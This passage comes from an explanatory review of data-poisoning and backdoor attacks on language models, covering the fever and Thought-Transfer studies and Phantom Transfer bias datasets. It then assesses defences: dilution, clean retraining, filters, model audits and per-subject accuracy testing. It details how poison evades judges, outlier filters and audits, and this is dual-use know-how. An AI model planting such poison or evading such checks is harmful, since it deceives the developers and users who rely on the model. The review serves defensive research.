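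The correct examples were much weaker than the poisoned ones. A hundred of them recovered two questions, and 400 of them, more than three for every poisoned example, recovered seven. One reason may be that they covered few distinct questions. GLM-4.6 answered each MedQA question five times, and the researchers kept the correct responses as separate examples, so 50 examples might represent only ten questions. (They report generating 300 correct fever examples with short rationales and don't explain how they reached 400.)

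The correct fever examples may also have done some harm. Xie and colleagues cite earlier work in which teaching a model new medical facts made it forget closely related ones. A run with correct fever examples and no poison would have shown whether this happened, but they don't report one.

The paper calls the absence of correct fever examples the critical condition for the attack's success. Its results don't support a claim that strong, since fever accuracy was about as low with 50 or 100 correct fever examples as with none.

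An ordinary dataset would probably offer more protection than the one in the main experiment, which had no correct fever examples. About 6.4% of MedQA's training questions mention fever, so a random sample of 1,300 would include about 84 of them. To get 400 correct fever examples, a developer would need about 6,200 random questions, which would also dilute 125 poisoned examples to only 2% of the data.

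### The number and share of poisoned examples

Dilution had a larger measured effect than correct fever examples did. In the following runs, none of the correct examples concerned fever.

| Poisoned examples | Correct examples | Poisoned share | Fever accuracy | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 650 | 8.8% | 77.1% | 78.3% |
| 63 | 1,300 | 4.6% | 77.6% | 80.0% |
| 125 | 1,300 | 8.8% | 71.6% | 78.9% |
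| 125 | 2,600 | 4.6% | 78.7% | 80.8% |
| 250 | 1,300 | 16.1% | 73.2% | 74.2% |
| 250 | 2,600 | 8.8% | 72.7% | 76.7% |
| 500 | 1,300 | 27.8% | 66.1% | 71.1% |

Doubling the correct examples to 2,600 cancelled most of the damage from 125 poisoned ones, but doubling the poisoned examples to 250 brought the damage back. However, 63 poisoned examples did little harm even when they made up 8.8% of the data. Xie and colleagues conclude that the attack needs both a minimum number and a minimum share of poisoned examples.

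The evidence for a minimum share is flawed because the researchers didn't have 2,600 correct examples with short rationales. They combined 1,300 short ones, averaging 38.6 Chinese characters, with 1,300 of medium length, averaging 298.5. If all the poisoned rationales were short, their share of the rationale text fell from about 9% to 1%, a much steeper drop than in their share of the examples. The longer rationales may also have explained the same questions again, in which case doubling the data added little new medical information.

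It's hard to say which way this biases the result. Fine-tuning on the medium-length correct examples alone lowered fever accuracy to 75.4%, so one might have expected adding them to lower the scores. No run used the 2,600 correct examples without poison. The difference between 71.6% and 78.7% is 13 questions, just enough to be significant. The inflammation experiment varied only the amount of poison. A minimum share is plausible, but a developer shouldn't treat 4.6% as a safe level.

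### Why backdoors are harder to dilute

Backdoors behave differently. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. With 250 of these documents, every model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the poison was 0.00016% of the training tokens. One hundred documents were too few to backdoor any of the models.

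The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The team taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. According to the curve they fitted to these results, an attacker would need only three or four more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate with a dataset 100 times as large. They warn that other formulas might fit about as well, but the dependence on dataset size is clearly weak.

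Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the clean data contradicts the planted behaviour. A trigger is usually a meaningless or very rare phrase, so almost nothing else in training contradicts its link to the bad response. False claims about fever conflict with what the model has already learned about medicine and with the correct examples. Even questions about other subjects can help, because they draw on some of the same medical knowledge.

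This explanation fits a detail of the Llama experiment. For every harmful request with a trigger, the training data included one without a trigger that the model should refuse. These examples were on the right subject but didn't weaken the backdoor, because they covered only the case where the trigger was absent.

Some further evidence suggests that damage without a trigger depends on the poisoned share. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of the training text and found that models' errors on clean text rose roughly as a power of the corrupted share. However, they compared models trained on the same total amount of text, so the number of corrupted tokens rose with the share, and the experiment can't show which of the two matters.

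Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In one experiment by Clarke and colleagues, a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second model trained on those lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the second model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael. This did not happen when they used general instruction data instead of the ordinary lists, or when they removed the names.

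A topic can act as the trigger. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were for safe dishes without fish. The model gave no harmful answers to a set of general questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful.

The fever dataset has the same layout, with bad examples on one subject and good examples on all the others. The good examples could in principle teach a model to confine its errors to fever, which would make the errors harder to notice in an overall score. That doesn't seem to have happened in the fever study, where doubling the good examples weakened the attack. The risk is still a reason to fill gaps in a dataset's coverage before adding examples on subjects it already covers well.

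### Clean training after the attack

A developer may learn of an attack only after fine-tuning, or may routinely train a downloaded model further. Chaudhari and colleagues tested whether further training would remove the behaviour that Thought-Transfer had planted. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the poisoned set for three passes, then for three more on an equally large clean set of reasoning problems. In a second version, they combined the clean set with the poisoned set.

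| Model | Attack success rate | GPQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, poisoned | 81% | 50.5% | 86.0% |
| 14B, then clean fine-tuning | 80% | 48.5% | 85.8% |
| 14B, then mixed fine-tuning | 83% | 52.0% | 86.6% |
| 3B, poisoned | 60% | 32.0% | 63.8% |
| 3B, then one pass of preference training | 56% | 31.3% | 61.8% |
| 3B, then two passes of preference training | 51% | 30.3% | 51.2% |

The attack success rates come from 100 test questions, so the changes in the larger model are changes of only one or two answers. A test this small could have missed a drop of several points, but clean fine-tuning clearly didn't remove the poisoned behaviour. The result for mixed fine-tuning is unsurprising, since it trained the model on the poisoned data again.

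Chaudhari and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned the attacker's reasoning as a concept rather than as a superficial pattern. A simpler explanation is that training on the clean data did little to change what the model recommends. If a reasoning problem never calls for a product recommendation, the model can solve it equally well whatever it would recommend, so its recommendations have little effect on the training loss.

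Preference training with DPO on 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect maths solutions did somewhat better on the 3B model. Attack success fell by 9 points, just short of statistical significance, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 12.6 points. Since maths training made the model worse at maths, the fall in attack success may reflect general damage rather than removal of the poisoned behaviour. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that a developer would need preference data designed for the purpose.

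Other experiments show that later training can work if there is enough of it or if it directly opposes the behaviour. Souly and colleagues trained Llama first on the poisoned examples and then on 100,000 clean ones, about 100 times as many as in the Thought-Transfer test. The clean examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero. They also gave GPT-3.5-turbo a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. Training it on about 100 German questions with English answers cut the success rate to below 30%, even though these examples were not designed around the trigger.

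The subject of the later examples matters too. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o that became broadly harmful after training on 6,000 insecure programs. Training it on about 120 secure programs restored normal behaviour on the main test, and a similar amount of correct health advice worked almost as well. But the model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code.

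Standard tests can also miss a remnant of the behaviour, though the one Dubiński and colleagues found was small. After training on 10,000 ordinary chat examples, 0.41% of answers to prompts that resembled the insecure code were harmful.

If a model has been poisoned to recommend a fictional chemistry textbook, the natural remedy would be to retrain it on correct answers to questions about how to study chemistry. A developer who has noticed the recommendation could write a hundred such answers in an afternoon. Nobody appears to have tried this defence against Thought-Transfer.

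A developer who hasn't noticed the attack would need honest examples from a trusted source on every subject users might ask about. *Phantom Transfer* makes the same point about mixing clean data into a poisoned set. Exam questions and textbooks can supply much of that material for medical knowledge. Unwanted recommendations are harder to cover in advance, because an attacker can attach one to almost any subject.

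## Tests against poison that contains no visible error

Most of the filters covered so far work by finding something wrong, such as a false claim, a step that doesn't follow or an unusual gradient, but some poisoned examples have none of these. *Phantom Transfer* describes datasets in which a faint bias towards a person, country or religion runs through thousands of short, innocuous answers. One example from a dataset that favours Catholicism is a question about the capital of Spain with the answer "Madrid". A fact-checker, a consistency rater and a human reader would presumably all pass it.

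### Eleven defences against a faint bias

*Phantom Transfer*, published in February 2026 and revised in October, appears to be the broadest test of data-level defences so far. The researchers fine-tuned four models on datasets that each favoured one target (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the UK). They asked each model about 50 questions, such as which president it admires most, and counted the answers that named the target. Without a defence, the attack success rate averaged 51% over 32 training runs. After training on clean data, models named the target 0.25% of the time.

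The eleven defences fall into six types:

- **Random removal** of 10% of the examples, as a control.
- **Two word-frequency filters**, which remove examples containing unusually common words. One compares the suspect data with a general reference set, the other with a clean version of the same dataset.
- **Two judges**, both using the language model GPT-5.1-mini. One has to work out from a sample what the poison might be. The other gets a full description of the attack, including its target.
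- **Paraphrasing**, in which GPT-5.1-mini rewrites every example.
- **Four outlier filters**, which look for examples with unusual internal activations.
- **A classifier** trained on examples of the actual poison.

The table shows how the first four types performed. Attack success is the average over four models and four targets.

| Defence | Poisoned examples flagged | Attack success afterwards |
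|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 10%, by design | 55.7% |
| Word frequency, general reference | 4.1–5.1% | 51.6% |
| Word frequency, clean version as reference | 4.3–5.4% | 52.8% |
| Judge without information | 0.1–1.2% | 53.3% |
| Judge with full description | 1.4–5.8% | 47.7% |
| Paraphrasing | Not applicable | 35.9% |

None of the filters caught more than 6% of the poison. On clean data, the basic word-frequency filter flagged 3.6% of examples and the basic judge flagged 7.8%, so neither could usefully separate poisoned from clean examples. Paraphrasing worked best, cutting the attack's success by about a third, but results were uneven. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the Reagan attack's success rate fell from 78% to 24%, while the UK attack's rose from 36% to 52%.

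The same kinds of filter did well against cruder attacks, so they weren't simply badly built. Both basic filters caught every example of a backdoor whose trigger was a nonsense word. A judge with a full description also caught every poisoned example in four other attacks and flagged almost no clean ones. Two of those attacks hid the answers to multiple-choice questions in a simple code. The word-frequency filter caught everything in one of the four attacks and nothing in another.

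The team tested the outlier filters and the classifier only on GPT-4.1 Mini. The table gives the attack success rate after each one.

| Target | Random removal | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Isolation forest | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 56% | 72% | 56% | 50% | 34% |
| Reagan | 78% | 64% | 78% | 82% | 68% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 49% | 65% | 57% | 76% | 0% |
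| UK | 36% | 30% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 36% |

Each score came from about 50 questions, so differences of less than about 14 points could easily be chance. By that standard, the outlier filters had little clear effect. The classifier stopped the Stalin attack completely and roughly halved the success of the Catholicism attack. It was trained on thousands of labelled examples of each of the four poisons, which no real developer would have. Even so, it identified which of five datasets an example came from only 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

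That accuracy suggests a stronger judge wouldn't solve the problem by examining one answer at a time, because each answer seems to contain very little evidence. A classifier that is right slightly more often than chance could still show, over thousands of examples, that a dataset leans towards Stalin. But the developer would already have to suspect a pro-Stalin bias and have examples of such poison for comparison.

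### How far this applies to rationales

The answers in these datasets are very short, often just a few words. A rationale gives a judge more to examine but also gives an attacker more room for bias. The paper reports that open-ended prompts passed on the bias better than prompts about things like arithmetic. This suggests that free-form reasoning could also pass it on well, though nobody appears to have tested this.

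The harm also differs, because a model that prefers Reagan to other presidents hasn't learned a false claim or a faulty step. A preference can spread through answers on any subject, whereas a false belief about typhoid probably has to appear somewhere in the training text. The results are therefore more relevant to Thought-Transfer than to the fever attack. Thought-Transfer planted recommendations, and a judge also mostly missed its subtler poison.

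The most important limitation is that the main datasets were entirely poisoned. The outlier filters had no clean majority to compare the poison with, so their failure is weak evidence of how they would do on a dataset with 1% or 10% poison. Another dataset, used for a backdoor version of the attack, was half clean. Neither paraphrasing nor the judge with a full description stopped that attack, but the paper doesn't report results for the outlier filters on it.

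The attack does not work for every target either. When the team tried 30 public figures, the success rate rose by at least 20 points for only four of them on the smallest Gemma-3 model, six on the middle one and eight on the largest. The successes included Marie Curie and Nelson Mandela, while attacks targeting George Orwell and Pablo Picasso had no effect on any of the three models.

### Filters for anomalous text

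*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, published in September 2026, describes a test in which researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 benign maths examples. The poisoned examples read like ordinary maths material but were meant to make the model leak other people's training data.

They tried three detectors of anomalous text, running each on the prompts alone, the responses alone and the two together. Five of the nine combinations caught no poison. The best result came from running a detector called CVDD on the responses alone, which caught 38.8% of the poison. About 37% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, compared with the 2% expected from random choice, but some 60 poisoned examples would have stayed in the dataset. Running CVDD on the prompts and responses together caught only 14.3%.

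A language model that judged each example's quality and safety caught 4.1% of the poisoned examples. Only 1.7% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, so picking examples at random would have worked at least as well.

The researchers removed duplicate texts before running the detectors, which may have hidden a useful clue. One detector's results on the prompts imply that the poisoned examples contained only about five distinct prompts. If so, each of these prompts appeared about 20 times in the original data, and a simple count of repeated prompts might have exposed the poison.

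### Questioning the trained model

A developer who can't find the poison in the data can look for its effects in the model. *Phantom Transfer* includes three kinds of audits of models trained to favour Reagan. The researchers asked each model direct questions, such as "Who or what is your loyalty towards?" In prefill audits, they wrote the opening words of the model's reply, such as "My loyalty is to", and let the model continue. They also used Petri, a tool that uses one language model to investigate another.

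Direct questioning worked best. GPT-5, acting as judge, flagged a problem in 100% of the evaluations of poisoned models, compared with 30% for an unpoisoned control, but it usually failed to identify what the problem was. It correctly identified steered opinions in 0% to 60% of cases, depending on the model, and its explanations mentioned Reagan in at most 40%. Prefill audits gave mixed results, and Petri's scores for poisoned models were close to those for the control.

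The control was a single Gemma-3 model, while the poisoned models came from several families, so some of the gap between 100% and 30% may reflect other differences between the models. A fairer control would fine-tune each model on clean answers of the same length.

The audits did much worse on backdoored models. These favoured Catholicism only when the prompt mentioned Reagan, so an auditor who didn't use that trigger mostly saw a normal model. Direct questioning raised suspicion in 20% of cases for GPT-4.1, 10% for GPT-4.1 Mini and none for OLMo-2, compared with 10% for the control. Gemma-3 was the exception at 80%, but the judge never identified the backdoor.

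A developer might have noticed a problem using an ordinary benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, GPT-4.1 Mini averaged 29% after training on poisoned datasets generated by Gemma-3, but 56% after training on a clean Gemma-3 dataset. The difference was smaller, 61% against 70%, when GPT-4.1 generated the data. But a developer would need a clean dataset in the same style to notice such a drop.

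### Poison confined to one kind of task

Benchmarks are less useful for detecting poison that affects only one kind of task. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that make a model mention something the attacker has chosen, such as a country, whenever it does a particular task, such as writing a poem. They added ten poisoned examples to 1,000 benign ones and fine-tuned 12 models with between 2 and 32 billion parameters. In the most vulnerable setting for each model, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on 11 of the 12. On average, the chosen content appeared in fewer than 0.5% of responses to other tasks, and scores on three standard benchmarks changed by one point.

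Longer responses were harder to poison. When the poisoned examples mentioned the chosen word once, the attack's success rate fell from 33.7% for 100-word responses to 11.4% for 1,000-word responses. A brief insertion may likewise have less effect in a long rationale, although the Thought-Transfer attack succeeded with long rationales.

The team also found a possible defence that doesn't require detecting the poison. When they calculated the loss on the prompt as well as the response, the attack's average success rate on three models fell from 38.6% to 17.7%, probably because the response then had less weight. This might help less with long rationales, which usually contain many more tokens than the prompt.

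Training all the parameters instead of using LoRA seemed even more effective: the attacks' average success rate was 4.7%, compared with 43.1% with LoRA. But full training also used a learning rate ten times lower. In later tests by some of the same researchers, attacks on fully trained models succeeded at a higher learning rate, so full training isn't a reliable defence on its own.

### Comparing the model with its original

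*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, October 2026) describes an audit for this kind of poison. The auditor needs access to the fine-tuned model and the original, plus a list of tasks that might be affected, but doesn't need the training data. The researchers used 141 tasks with up to 30 prompts each.

The first stage finds the tasks on which fine-tuning changed the model most:

1. The original model continues each prompt for up to 64 tokens.
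2. Both models read the same prompt and continuation. At every position, the auditor records the probabilities each model gives to the possible next tokens.
3. The auditor measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, averages the result for each task, and keeps the three tasks with the highest averages.

The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p and q are the two models' probabilities and m is their average, then

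JS(p, q) = ½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m), summed over the possible next tokens

It is 0 when the models agree completely and log 2 when they have no possible token in common.

A high score doesn't prove poisoning, because harmless fine-tuning also changes a model. The second stage therefore looks for suspicious text:

4. Both models write three responses to each prompt in the three tasks, up to 90 per model and task.
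5. Software looks for strings of one to six words that recur in the fine-tuned model's responses but never appear in the original's. Each string must also contain a meaningful word that is absent from the prompt.
6. If one such string appears in at least 60% of the responses, the audit reports the model as poisoned and names the task and the string.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on 108 poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They varied the task, the planted content and the number of poisoned examples (10, 30 or 50, alongside 1,000 benign ones). They called an attack successful if the planted content appeared in at least 60% of responses, and 53 of the models met that threshold.

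| Part of the audit | Poisoned models | Clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned task among the top three | 73 of 108 | Not applicable |
| Text search, given the correct task | 64 of 108 detected | 0 of 430 tasks flagged |
| Whole method, correct task reported | 56 of 108 | 1 of 30 models flagged |
| Whole method, successful attacks only | 45 of 53 | Not applicable |

The results were similar for a Qwen model, with 61 of 108 correct reports. The high detection rate for successful attacks is to be expected, because the text search and the definition of success use the same 60% threshold, so the search will find an attacker's distinctive word if it appears in 60% of the responses. The low false positive rate is more informative, though the researchers refined two of their rules after looking at false positives from the same clean models. None of the six clean models they trained afterwards triggered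 an alarm.

Both stages matter. Searching for text on all 141 tasks flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and identified the correct task for only 16 poisoned ones. Without the comparison with the original model's responses, the text search detected 107 of the 108 poisoned models but also flagged 96 of the 430 clean tasks.

Access to the models' internal states didn't help much. Comparing their hidden states with the original model's put the poisoned task in the top three for 25 models, versus 73 using token probabilities. When the researchers used clean fine-tuned models as the reference instead, the poisoned task was in the top three for all 108. An existing scanner for backdoor triggers flagged none of the 18 poisoned models tested, because they had no trigger.

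### Where the comparison fails

The auditor has to guess the poisoned task in advance. When the researchers removed it from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 models as clean. When the auditor's prompts were worded differently from the training prompts, the method identified the correct task for 34 models instead of 55, partly because the attacks also became weaker.

A broad training set makes the shortlist less reliable. With benign data from 20 tasks, the method gave correct reports for 8 of 12 poisoned models. With 100 tasks it gave only one, although most of the attacks still worked. Extending the shortlist to ten tasks brought the number of correct reports back to 8. With the 20-task data, however, the longer shortlist reduced correct reports to 6 and caused a false alarm.

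The text search also depends on the same words recurring. It did worst on long narratives, where it detected 5 of 36 poisoned models, mainly because the planted content rarely appeared. It also did worse when the attacker's content could be any member of a category, such as any Central American country.

Thought-Transfer's fictional textbook would be an almost ideal target for this search, because the poisoned model usually recommended it by name and the original model would be unlikely to mention it. The auditor would only need to include study advice in the list of tasks.

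The fever attack would be much harder to find. False explanations of different diseases may share no distinctive phrase, and the original model also uses terms such as "remittent fever". In the medical study's tests, the model gave its answer letter first, which leaves almost no text to search. The first stage could still help if the auditor replaced the list of tasks with a list of medical subjects, then tested the model's accuracy on the highest-ranked ones. In a test on eight models that another team's attack had altered to misbehave on one concept, such as physics, the first stage ranked the right concept in the top three of 33 for seven of them.

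### How many questions each subject needs

Testing accuracy separately for each subject is the most direct way to find damage like that in the fever study, where the poison lowered accuracy from about 80% to 72%. A standard formula gives the number of questions needed. The results below are new calculations, not published findings.

Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 72% at the 5% significance level. If the original and fine-tuned models answer separate random samples of questions, the number needed for each model is

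n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.72 × 0.28) / (0.80 − 0.72)² ≈ 440

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. If both models answered the same questions, about 220 would be enough by Wang's rule of thumb. The medical study's 183 fever questions were slightly too few by this standard and gave about a 70% chance of detecting such a fall.

A developer who doesn't know the attacker's subject has to test many subjects. If the model is unharmed and the tests are independent, testing 20 subjects at a 5% significance level gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of subjects, but each test then needs more questions to detect the same harm.

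| Subjects tested | Questions per subject, separate samples | Questions per subject, same questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440 | 220 |
| 20 | 840 | 430 |
| 100 | 1,060 | 530 |

Testing 20 subjects would require about 8,500 questions if both models answered the same ones and none counted towards two subjects. The test set in the medical study had 3,426. One way to use fewer questions is to screen every subject with a smaller set, then use new questions to retest the few subjects with the largest falls. This would miss some smaller falls, and the new questions need answers from a trusted source.

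Even a real drop in accuracy doesn't prove that someone poisoned the data, since long but correct rationales also lowered accuracy on fever questions in the medical study. A developer can partly account for this by comparing the model with one fine-tuned on trusted data in the same style, if such data exist.

Accuracy tests will also miss poison that affects only the reasoning, but reading a small sample of rationales may reveal it. At the lower dose that Foerster and colleagues tested, about a tenth of the rationales drifted to the wrong problem. A reader who checked 30 rationales on affected problems would therefore have about a 96% chance of seeing at least one that had drifted.
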